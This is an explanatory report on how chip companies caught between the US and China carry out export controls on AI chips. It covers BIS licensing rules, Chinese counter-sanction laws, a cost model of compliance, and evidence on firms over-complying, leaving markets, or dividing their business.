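# How companies caught between rival governments carry out technology controls, and what this means for AI chips and models

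## Controls, the companies that apply them, and the governments on both sides

An export control is a law that forbids companies to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or requires them to get a licence first. Since 2018 the United States has tightened such laws to limit China's access to advanced computer chips, its ability to make them, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on them. Officials write the rules, but private companies carry them out. A firm that makes, ships or rents out a chip has to find out who the customer is and turn away forbidden ones, which makes the firm an enforcement point. Two governments usually have power over it. The controlling government imposes the control and expects the company to apply it. The opposing government is the control's target, and it can punish the company for obeying because it may have the company's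 customers, offices or raw materials within its reach. How well a control works therefore depends on what companies do when obeying one government exposes them to punishment by the other.

Nvidia, the American designer of the most widely used AI chips, was caught between the US and Chinese governments in the summer of 2025. It had designed the H20 chip to satisfy US limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks" in the same chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, Associated Press). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Neither government had accused it of breaking an export rule.

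### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern most commercial goods with possible military uses. A seller has to determine whether the regulations cover an item and, if so, whether it needs a licence for the particular destination, user and use. If it does, the seller applies and BIS reviews the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

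In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the conditions. Applicants must certify that the exports will not materially delay US orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users. They must also identify the downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. Such a licence makes the seller monitor its customer for as long as the chips run, in a country where, as Tang and Tran point out, US officials have little power to check.

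Other controls apply to particular buyers. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, institutes, government bodies and individuals to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the list began in 1997 with organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. BIS now also lists organisations for any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Reviewers of licence applications usually start from a presumption of denial. Listing does not outlaw every deal, but BIS treats any transaction with a listed organisation as a "red flag" that calls for extra care. It expects sellers to check buyers against the list themselves and to treat close variants of an address, such as "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" in Hong Kong, as the same.

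Controls that apply to a list of named companies leave gaps. A branch office of a listed company counts as the company, but a separately incorporated subsidiary does not, unless it acts as a front. In November 2020 Huawei, a listed Chinese technology company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed partnerships with US and foreign suppliers after the sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations. It suspended the rule two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

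### Why US rules reach goods made abroad

Controls that stopped at the US border would miss most advanced chips, because factories in Taiwan make them. BIS therefore claims authority over many items that never enter the United States. Its regulations, whose scope is set out in *Part 734*, cover everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover a foreign product if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10% for a few embargoed countries. For example, a German laboratory instrument worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled US parts is generally outside the regulations if the buyer is in China and inside them if the buyer is in Iran. For some products, such as certain chipmaking machines that contain a US chip, the threshold is zero.

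The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering goods that contain no US parts. It dates from May 1959, according to Akin Gump's *US government clarifies reorganizes and renames descriptions of how foreign produced items*. Its present form, set out in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), covers foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. It also covers items made in a plant if the plant or one of its major components is itself such a product. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any company in the world that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei.

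A Taiwanese factory may need Washington's permission to fill a Chinese order. If Washington refuses and Chinese law forbids the factory to abide by that refusal, the factory has to resolve the conflict itself. Under the opening section of Part 734, complying with US rules does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law.

### The chip rules in order

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, to China.
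- October 2023: BIS (2023) revises that rule and adds tests of total performance and performance density, which catch chips that Nvidia had adjusted to fall below the first limits.
- April 2025: the government requires a licence for the H20, which stops its sale to China.
- July and August 2025: the government lifts the block, then approves H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips.
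- November 2026: BIS (2026) extends the controls to data centres in third countries that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but it formally removed most of it only with the November 2026 rule. For the eighteen months in between, it was unclear which parts companies still had to follow, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

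### What each company can see of the final user

The supply chain for AI starts with the makers of chipmaking tools, such as Applied Materials in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands. Their machines are huge, expensive and dependent on the maker's engineers for installation and repair, so a toolmaker normally knows which factory has which machine, but it knows far less about whose chips the factory makes with it. The first buyer may also pass a tool on to another company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government accused some of the Chinese firms it listed in September 2025 of supplying controlled tools to SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker already on the list.

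Foundries are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. A foundry has the design files and can judge how powerful a chip will be. But the company that placed the order may be a front, and the finished chips go on to packaging firms and to customers the foundry never meets. BIS has responded by requiring foundries to treat an advanced logic chip as a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer or the foundry can show that the chip is something else. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways of showing this.

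Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD know exactly what their chips can do but often know the least about where they end up. They sell largely to distributors and server makers, so two or three sales may separate them from the user. Server makers are closer to the user because they deliver a working machine to an address, and often install it and honour its warranty. They can learn a lot about where the machine will be used if the address is a data centre, but little if it is a reseller's warehouse.

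Cloud companies, including "neoclouds" (newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips), keep the hardware and rent out its computing power, so they see much more of how it is used than chip sellers do. Tang and Tran observe that cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can, in principle, cut a customer off in real time, which no chip seller can do. But customers can hide their identity, and Chinese-linked customers have reportedly done so by renting through intermediaries. A customer can also spread a job over many small rentals. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if ten clusters can share one sensitive job, the threshold that triggers scrutiny has to fall about tenfold, and providers then end up monitoring many researchers and start-ups who have done nothing wrong.

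Model developers are at the end of the supply chain. A company that offers its model as an online service can read users' requests, so it can see more of what they are doing than any other company in the chain. It also has an account name and a payment method for each user, though these may be false. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can see almost nothing of how people use the model afterwards.

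US law partly allows for these differences through the knowledge standard, the test of what a seller knew or had reason to know about the buyer. The standard limits a company's liability for uses it could not have discovered. It also gives companies a reason to avoid learning too much about their buyers, although the regulations count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

### What the opposing government can do

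A blocking law forbids companies to obey another government's sanctions or controls, or lets those harmed sue. The European Union has had a blocking statute since 1996, aimed at US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. China's Ministry of Commerce issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. According to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*, they address foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese parties from doing normal business with third countries. A US ban on a Taiwanese factory's sale to a Chinese buyer comes closer to that description than a US ban on selling the same buyer an American chip, which does not fit it well.

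The ministry used these powers against US sanctions for the first time on 2 May 2026. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, it told Chinese citizens and organisations not to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refiners that Washington had accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The broader Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organisation to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations. It also lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts, and lets the government freeze the assets of those responsible and ban dealings with them.

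In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added Decree 835, on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning foreign laws that China thinks reach too far beyond their own borders. As Reed Smith describes the decree, the State Council's legal department first identifies a foreign measure as improper, weighing among other things whether the foreign country has a proper connection to the conduct it regulates. After that, nobody may implement the measure or help implement it. Officials can put those who do on a Malicious Entity List, freeze their property in China, refuse them visas, bar them from trade and investment, and fine them. They can extend the same penalties to companies that a listed party controls. They can also send a prohibition order to one named company, and a Chinese firm that loses business can sue for compensation. The foreign direct product rule is an obvious candidate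 for such a finding. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decree and its companion on supply chains, Decree 834, as mainly organizing and selectively expanding tools that China had built since 2020.

China has its own lists and export controls. In April 2025 it put 11 US firms on its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trade with China and from new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The same month it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 US organisations. A 2024 measure had already banned, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to antimony and to gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. All of these measures are suspended. The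 suspensions for the listed firms run for two months from 10 November 2026, and the one for materials runs to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The US suspension of its affiliates rule ends on 10 January. A company planning its supplies for spring 2027 has to allow for all of these controls returning at once.

Much of the pressure on Nvidia has come through ordinary regulators. China's antitrust authority attached conditions to a Nvidia deal in 2020, including a requirement to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, the Congressional Research Service reports. US rules later barred Nvidia from selling many of those processors to China. In September 2025 the authority announced that Nvidia had violated the terms. Beijing can also keep out chips that US rules allow. Tang and Tran cite reports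 that officials approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese ones.

### Ways of behaving, in one invented sale

Suppose Country A requires a licence for any chip that scores 100 or more on a speed test if the user is a company from Country B, wherever the chip is. Country B lets its companies sue anyone who turns them away because of that rule. Alder, a chip designer in Country A, receives an order for 1,000 chips that score 120 from a distributor in a third country. The distributor wants them for a local data centre owned by a Country B company.

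| Behaviour | Meaning | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Applying the control as written | Asks who owns the data centre, finds out, and applies for a licence before shipping |
| Over-compliance | Refusing lawful business because it lies close to something forbidden | Refuses the order, and stops selling even its slowest chips in the region |
| Working to the limit | Changing a product or deal so that it falls just inside the rule | Designs a chip that scores 99 and offers that |
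| Dilution | Keeping to the letter of a control while weakening its effect | Has the distributor tick a box marked "no Country B user", and lobbies to raise the limit to 150 |
| Failure to look | Not establishing who the user is when there is reason to ask | Sees that the money comes from a bank in Country B, and asks nothing |
| Circumvention | Supplying what the rule forbids by a route that breaks it | Knows who the user is and puts another name on the invoice |
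| Leaving | Giving up the market | Closes its Country B business and sells nothing to Country B companies anywhere |
| Dividing | Splitting the company so that each part answers to one government | Turns its Country B business into a separate company with its own owners and chips |

Several of these responses overlap. Working to the limit and dilution both respect the wording of the rule, but Country A can test a chip that scores 99 and change the limit if it dislikes the result. It has no such test for a carelessly completed form. Over-compliance does nothing more to carry out Country A's rule and still exposes Alder to legal action in Country B, since a customer whom Alder refused a slow chip has lost business that the rule didn't restrict. Failure to look may be an offence, depending on what a court decides Alder had reason to know.

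The table omits diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user or place, because the buyer does it. Alder might check everything properly, sell to a genuine local data centre, and learn a year later that the owner had resold the chips across the border. An inspector who found the chips in Country B could not tell from them whether Alder had been honest, careless or crooked. The signed form in Alder's files would look much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the inspector would need Alder's emails and payment records, and some account of the questions its staff had decided not to ask.

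## When complying pays: the company's calculation

Economists usually study a decision to obey or break a rule by comparing what each choice is worth to the decision-maker. Alder's order for 1,000 chips shows how this works for a company between two governments. Suppose the order is worth $20 million, and Alder has looked into the buyer and knows that a Country B company owns the data centre and that Country A would refuse a licence. Alder can ship anyway or turn the order down.

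Call the value of the sale V and the share of it that Alder keeps as profit m. Chips cost a great deal to design and fairly little to make, so m can be high. At 0.6, the profit is $12 million. If Alder ships, it earns m·V, but with probability p Country A catches it and imposes a penalty F. On average, shipping is worth m·V − p·F. If Alder refuses, it earns nothing on the order, and with probability q Country B retaliates at a cost of R, so refusing is worth −q·R. Refusing is at least as good as shipping when −q·R ≥ m·V − p·F, which rearranges to:

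p·F ≥ m·V + q·R

Compliance pays when the expected penalty is at least as large as the lost profit plus the expected retaliation.

Suppose Country A has copied its penalties from the United States. The U.S. Code lets the Commerce Secretary fine a violator up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* page puts the inflation-adjusted fixed amount at $374,474 from January 2025. Alder's sale is worth $20 million, so F is $40 million. Without retaliation, compliance pays only if p is at least 12/40, or 30%. If Alder also sees a one-in-ten chance of losing Country B business worth $40 million, expected retaliation is $4 million, and p has to reach 16/40, or 40%.

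Those numbers are hard to reach, because p is the chance that officials find the sale, prove the violation and impose the full penalty. If they find half of all such sales, prove a violation in four fifths of those, and impose the maximum in three quarters of the cases they prove, p is 30%.

Because the maximum penalty grows with the sale, a bigger sale doesn't by itself make cheating more or less attractive. The incentive depends on the margin and the retaliation, each as a share of the sale. A 5% chance of punishment is enough to deter a distributor with a 10% margin. If the buyer, shut out of the legal market, pays double the normal price, the distributor's profit rises to 55% of the sale and the required chance rises to 27.5%. For sales below about $187,000, the fixed amount sets the maximum penalty instead, so an 8% chance is enough for a $50,000 sale at Alder's margin.

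Retaliation isn't tied to the size of the sale in this way, because Country B can threaten everything Alder owns or sells there over one refused order. Once expected retaliation passes $28 million, complying costs Alder more than $40 million, and it does better by breaking Country A's rule even if Country A is certain to catch it. A company can easily be in this position if the order is small and its business in the opposing country is large.

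### Becker's model and its limits

The left side of the inequality comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). In his model, the public chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which helps to set the probability of conviction, and the size and form of the punishment. A person commits an offence if its expected utility, averaged over escaping and being punished, is higher than that of doing something else. The model assumes that offenders weigh probabilities and penalties consistently, and it predicts fewer offences when the probability of conviction or the penalty rises.

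The inequality assumes, as Becker's analysis does not, that the company cares only about averages. A 30% chance of a $40 million penalty and a 3% chance of a $400 million penalty both cost $12 million on average, so such a company would treat them alike. A board that dislikes risk would fear the $400 million penalty more. In Becker's analysis, raising the penalty by a given percentage deters such a board more than raising the probability by the same percentage, and the reverse holds for offenders who enjoy risk. Detecting violations is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so the analysis favours rare, very large fines. US law mostly prevents this for civil fines by capping F at twice the value of the transaction, so BIS has to catch more violations or rely on other consequences.

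A government also can't collect more in fines than the violator has. Suppose a distributor with $1 million in assets handles Alder's $20 million order at a 10% margin. It earns $2 million, and if Country A catches it, the owners can let it go bankrupt. They come out ahead even if they are certain to be caught, unless officials can penalize them personally or seize the profit. The same maximum fine can therefore deter Alder but have almost no effect on a company recently set up to buy its chips.

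### What the inequality leaves out

The U.S. Code makes wilful violation of the controls a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The fine is small beside a $20 million sale, so for a large company the deterrent is mostly the prison term, which managers would have to serve themselves. Because prosecutors have to prove wilfulness, managers also have a personal reason not to ask who the buyer is.

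BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in transactions subject to the export regulations. For a company that sells mainly abroad, this may cost far more than any fine. If Alder expected to lose $60 million in future profit on top of the $40 million penalty, the required p would fall from 30% to 12%. The threat is less credible against a company whose products the controlling government needs. The main supplier of AI chips, for example, knows that a denial order shutting it down would hurt the country that issued it.

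A violator benefits when punishment comes late. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, points out that in recent smuggling cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. In one of those cases, prosecutors alleged exports from October 2022 to July 2025. If Alder earns its profit now, pays the penalty three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, a $40 million penalty is worth about $30 million today. The table gives the chance of punishment at which compliance starts to pay under these variations.

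| What Alder loses if Country A catches it | No retaliation | Expected retaliation of $4 million | Expected retaliation of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum penalty, $40 million | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Half the maximum, $20 million | 60% | 80% | No chance is high enough |
| The maximum, three years later | 40% | 53% | No chance is high enough |
| The maximum plus $60 million in lost exports | 12% | 16% | 32% |

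Nobody can say where real companies stand in this table, because p is unknown. Officials can count only the violations they find, and the rest can only be roughly estimated. *5G CATS*, for example, repeats an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

Companies can change p themselves, because one that breaks a rule by mistake and discovers it later can report itself. Early (2019), a political scientist who studies sanctions, argues that large penalties encourage this because the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US financial sanctions, is more lenient with companies that report themselves. If reporting halves the penalty, a company that counts only money should report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%, whatever the size of the penalty. Size matters once reporting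 has costs of its own, such as lawyers and a long internal review, because the saving must then be large enough to cover them. So Early's argument is strongest where companies already expect the government to catch them.

Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage compliance. A well-known American company that armed a rival would lose customers and political support at home. But a company that applied the control strictly may look like an unreliable supplier in the opposing country, and buyers there may leave even if their government doesn't order them to. The inequality counts only government retaliation, so it understates the cost of complying.

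The inequality also treats Alder as a single decision-maker. A sales director on a 1% commission would make $200,000 from the order, would pay none of the $40 million, and might expect to have changed jobs before any investigation. A compliance officer gets no commission and takes the blame if a bad sale goes through, so he has reason to refuse doubtful orders that the owners would want to accept. Staff in Country B face that country's courts and police, whatever head office decides. Alder's decision can therefore depend on who handles the order.

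A company also has options between shipping and refusing. If Alder can lawfully sell the buyer a chip that scores 99 and earn $8 million on it, obeying the rule costs it only $4 million, and complying pays once p reaches 10%. Products designed to stay within the limit weaken a control, but they also make violating it less tempting.

Governments also change their minds, as Washington did over the H20. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, an issue brief, calls the second Trump administration's approach to controls on China transactional and attributes the pause in the affiliates rule to Chinese pressure over rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. If Alder thinks there is an even chance that Country A will soon lift its rule and that the buyer will wait, refusing now costs it only half the profit on average, so p need only be 15% for compliance to pay. But officials who expect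 to trade a rule away have little reason to prosecute violations, which lowers p. And if pressure got one rule paused, the opposing government has learned that pressure works, which raises q. The last two effects seem likely to outweigh the first where a control is openly part of a trade negotiation.

### Governments that have to police their own companies

So far p has been a fixed number, but governments choose how hard to look. In *Imposing Sanctions*, Morgan and Bapat (2003) model that choice as a game between a government that imposes sanctions (the "sender") and its domestic firms, some of which want to keep trading with the target. They look for the conditions under which a firm obeys. In their account, the sender can impose the costs of lost trade and investment only to the extent that it can induce its own firms to stop doing business with the target, so a sanction that looks severe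 on paper may cost the target very little.

*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2014) questions their assumption that the government wants obedience. Its game-theoretic model predicts that governments imposing sanctions often have reasons not to enforce them against their own firms, because restricting trade also hurts the government's own side. Suppose a competitor in a third country would fill any order that Alder refused. Country B would get its chips either way, and punishing Alder would hand the income to the competitor. If nobody else makes such chips, each refusal keeps chips from Country B, and enforcement is worthwhile. Both the government's and the company's decisions therefore depend mainly on whether rivals can replace the company's product.

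Trade figures for chipmaking suggest that rivals can partly replace American suppliers that comply with export controls. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, matches unilateral US controls on exports to China with monthly trade in the same products from other countries in the supply chain. US chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. The data cover short-term effects and show which countries exported the goods, but not who owns the factories. A plant in Singapore may belong to an American company lawfully supplying China from there, or to a competitor taking its place. Customs records do not distinguish between these cases, which have quite different implications for how far American companies went along with the controls.

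Statistical studies had repeatedly found either no link between international cooperation and the success of sanctions, or a negative one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) attributes this to enforcement problems, because members of a coalition or their private firms defect after it forms. Each government in a coalition has its own p in the inequality, so orders will tend to move to the companies that face the lowest p.

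US practice has sometimes fitted Bapat and Kwon's prediction. Early and Preble (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, reported that the first Trump administration issued more than a thousand new sanctions designations a year, almost double its predecessor's rate, while taking significantly fewer formal actions against violators. A reluctance to punish could explain this pattern, but so could a staff shortage or a shift to fewer, larger cases.

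Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 theory of "weaponised interdependence" explains why a government would work through companies. They argued that global networks such as payment systems and the internet have concentrated around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut rivals off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The theory predicts that such states can coerce others and that states without hubs will be vulnerable. It deals less with the companies that run the hubs, but a state has this power only if those companies obey, so the inequality must hold for them. China has chokepoints of its own in materials such as gallium, and it can raise the right side of the inequality by threatening companies that depend on them.

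### Evidence from trade and company records

Penalties do seem to reduce trade. Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, studied US trade with sanctioned countries from 2003 to 2015. They expected trade to be lower after OFAC penalised violators, and lower still when penalties were more frequent or severe. They found that enforcement actions did reduce trade, as a rise in p·F should. But they measured total trade, much of which is legal, so a fall could mean that smugglers stopped smuggling or that honest exporters gave up lawful business.

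A companion study, Early and Peterson's *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. It found that trade between US sanctions targets and third countries over the same years fell significantly after US enforcement actions, even when the punished party came from neither country. Companies evidently react to penalties against others. Early and Peterson link this to over-compliance, which is best known among banks, but a correlation in trade between countries can't establish any one exporter's reasons.

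The most detailed evidence on export controls themselves comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, revised in 2025, that follows individual American suppliers. The researchers matched every Chinese organisation on the Entity List and two related BIS lists to a commercial database of who supplies whom. They found 92 listed Chinese companies with 358 US suppliers, 176 of which had a relationship that overlapped with the listing. They compared suppliers whose customer BIS had listed with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

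Affected suppliers ended relationships with listed customers, as the law intended. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than unaffected suppliers did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. The two groups of suppliers had not been diverging before the listings. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries.

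The simple inequality does not easily explain why suppliers dropped unlisted customers. Selling to them was generally legal, so F should have been close to zero. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared the goods would be resold to listed companies, or that the first listing alerted them to the chance of more listings. For the fear of resale alone to justify dropping a customer, at Alder's margin and the maximum fine, the chance of resale multiplied by the chance of being punished for it would have to reach 30%. Few ordinary customers can have looked that risky. Either the suppliers had much lower margins than Alder, or they were weighing more than the fine, such as the risk of losing export privileges or the cost of checking each buyer.

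Chinese customers may have ended some of these relationships themselves, since they had good reason to drop American suppliers who might be cut off next. The database does not record which side ended a relationship. It also relies on public filings, websites, press releases and news reports, so a supplier that kept selling through an unannounced distributor would look the same as one that had stopped. The study is therefore strong evidence that open trade fell, but much weaker evidence that suppliers obeyed the controls.

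The same authors measured the cost to shareholders. Using 250 listing events that involved 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, they found that a supplier's shares fell by 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average loss was $857 million in market value, and the total was $130 billion. Revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks tightened their lending. The fall in share prices implies that investors expected real losses and didn't think suppliers would carry on as before by getting around the controls. But share prices also reflect expected retaliation and the fear of further listings, so they can't be used to separate m·V from q·R. The company-level estimates may also be too high, because the authors dropped 17 of the 156 cases in which the first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. With those cases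 included, the results pointed the same way but were noisier.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines a case outside the rivalry with China. It uses records of individual export transactions and treats the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia as a natural experiment. Affected firms became less likely to send the targeted goods to Russia. They also exported less of other products and less to other destinations, and their average payroll fell. An exporter that loses one market may no longer sell enough to justify its export staff, or it may become nervous about exporting in general. Either could explain these results. The paper also finds that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so a growing number of sales involve this calculation.

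All of this evidence comes from settings where obeying Washington was fairly safe. The OFAC studies end in 2015, and Crosignani and colleagues note that sanctions often fall on small countries or on a few organisations with little global reach. Their supply-chain data run to the third quarter of 2023, well before China first used its blocking rules against US sanctions. The estimates therefore describe companies for which q·R was small. A company that now expects Chinese penalties for obeying has less reason to behave as those suppliers did.

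## Doing more than the rule requires, leaving a market, or dividing the company

The American suppliers over-complied when they dropped unlisted Chinese customers after BIS had listed a different one. A company that over-complies stays in the market but turns away some lawful customers. A company that leaves stops serving everyone there, and its reasons may have little to do with the control. A company that divides keeps serving both sides through separate businesses, each under one government. The difference matters to the controlling government because a company that over-complies can still monitor its remaining customers and cut them off, while one that has left or lost its local business usually can't.

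### Why companies refuse lawful business

Over-compliance has no agreed legal definition. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) defines it broadly as passing up a deal that a company would otherwise want and that the sanctions do not legally require it to refuse. For example, a US bank may end all dealings with a Russian bank when the sanctions bar only certain services, or drop a bank because officials have sanctioned one of its shareholders. Verdier also counts European banks that apply US sanctions even though these do not bind them. The US government encourages this with secondary sanctions, which threaten foreigners with penalties, such as losing US business, for dealing with a sanctioned party outside the United States.

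Unclear rules and the cost of checking buyers can lead a company to refuse lawful sales. Suppose a distributor with a 10% margin receives a $10,000 order. It sees a 2% chance that the buyer is a front for a forbidden user and, if so, a 30% chance that BIS would catch the sale and impose the maximum fine, which for an order this small is a fixed $374,474. The expected penalty is about $2,250, more than the $1,000 profit. A proper check on the buyer would cost $1,500, also more than the profit. The distributor does best to refuse the order, even though 98 of every 100 such buyers are lawful.

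On a $10 million order with the same odds, the profit is $1 million and the expected penalty is $120,000. Even a $50,000 check is worth paying for, so the distributor investigates the buyer and ships if it finds nothing wrong. Small customers therefore bear most of the over-compliance, regardless of their conduct.

Assuming the maximum fine for an honest mistake is pessimistic, but companies have some reason to do so. The Commerce Department fined the delivery company FedEx for carrying controlled items to forbidden destinations. FedEx objected that it moves millions of packages a day without knowing their contents, but a federal appeals court upheld the department's view that it was liable anyway. Foreign banks that removed identifying details from dollar payments argued that their own offices had already checked the payments, but many still paid large fines. Verdier concludes that a company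 carefully staying just within a rule can look to prosecutors like one trying to evade it.

Vague rules add to the risk. Verdier gives the example of a joint venture in Russia with an American chief executive. As a Russian company, the venture may deal with sanctioned customers, but she may not take part in those deals. She could step aside, but US officials might doubt that a chief executive had really done so. Companies also expect rules to expand, so they may drop a customer that officials might list next year. Gordon (2025) likewise traces over-compliance to ambiguous rules combined with heavy enforcement.

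Retaliation can have the opposite effect. If each refusal cost the distributor more than about $530 on average, in damages or lost business, checking the $10,000 buyer would be cheaper than refusing it. A law that lets refused customers sue can therefore, at least in principle, reduce over-compliance without causing any violations, because the company does best by checking the buyer more carefully.

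Lawyers disagree about whether over-compliance harms the government that imposed the control. Smith and Poplin (2023), in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”*, argue that US officials did not foresee how cautious companies would become, and that this caution sometimes undermined US foreign policy. Verdier doubts that anyone can tell whether there is too much over-compliance. Officials could write more precise guidance, but that would also show evaders what they can get away with and make it harder to act against schemes officials had not foreseen.

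Refusing sales that the rules allow helps a government that wants to weaken a whole economy, but it undermines a policy meant to stop a few dangerous buyers while ordinary trade continues. US chip policy towards China has included both aims. Over-cautious sellers advance the original controls, which sought to limit how much computing power China could get, but they frustrate the January 2026 policy on the H200, which was meant to let approved customers buy.

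Overcompliance also harms third parties. Völkerrechtsblog's *How (Over)Compliance by Private Actors Can Violate the Right to Health* (2023) describes patients in Iran with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, who can't get vital medicine because the supplier fears a US fine. US sanctions programmes usually permit sales of medicine. In December 2022 OFAC widened the permissions and told banks they could rely on information they would have in the ordinary course of business. Verdier expects this to have a limited effect, because a permission doesn't oblige a bank to process a payment too small to cover the cost of checking it. The distributor refused the $10,000 order for the same reason.

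### Iran after 2018

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The French oil company Total then held a contract to develop part of South Pars, a large offshore gas field. French law allowed it to continue, but Total said US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. It left the project that summer. In November SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks, suspended a number of Iranian banks. It cited the stability of the financial system and did not mention US sanctions.

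Total had a stronger reason to leave than a seller being cautious near the edge of a rule, because the United States had threatened to punish exactly this kind of project. Its own government still allowed the project. In the summer of 2018, the European Union added the restored US measures to its blocking statute, which prohibited EU companies from obeying them, even by deliberate omission. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if defying the foreign law would seriously damage its interests.

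The main test of that prohibition was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), a dispute over telephone and internet connections. Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns, had a branch in Germany and bought the connections from Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. The bank had always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without them. About half of the Deutsche Telekom group's turnover came from the United States.

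On 16 November 2018, eleven days after the US sanctions took effect, Telekom immediately ended all of Bank Melli's contracts. It did the same to at least four other customers with links to Iran. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the bank's connections running until the normal notice periods ended, the last of them in January 2021. In December 2018 Telekom gave ordinary notice without giving reasons. Bank Melli sued, arguing that Telekom's only motive was to comply with US sanctions. Telekom replied that it was free to end a contract whenever it liked. German courts had disagreed about whether the blocking statute applied when no US authority had ordered the company to act, so the appeal court in Hamburg referred the question to the EU court.

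The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the court's press summary, sets out the answers:

- The prohibition applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to do anything. The threat contained in the US law is enough.
- A company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying US law, however, it has to prove that it was not.
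- A national court may annul the termination, but only if this does not harm the company out of proportion to the purpose of the statute. Judges have to weigh how likely the company's losses are and how large, and may take into account whether it asked the Commission for an exemption.

The second answer shifts the burden of proof because the customer has no access to evidence of the company's motives. The court's Advocate General, who gives it an independent opinion before it rules, had gone further. He argued that companies should have to justify the termination, since otherwise one could carry out US policy without saying so. The court left the German judges to weigh Telekom's own case.

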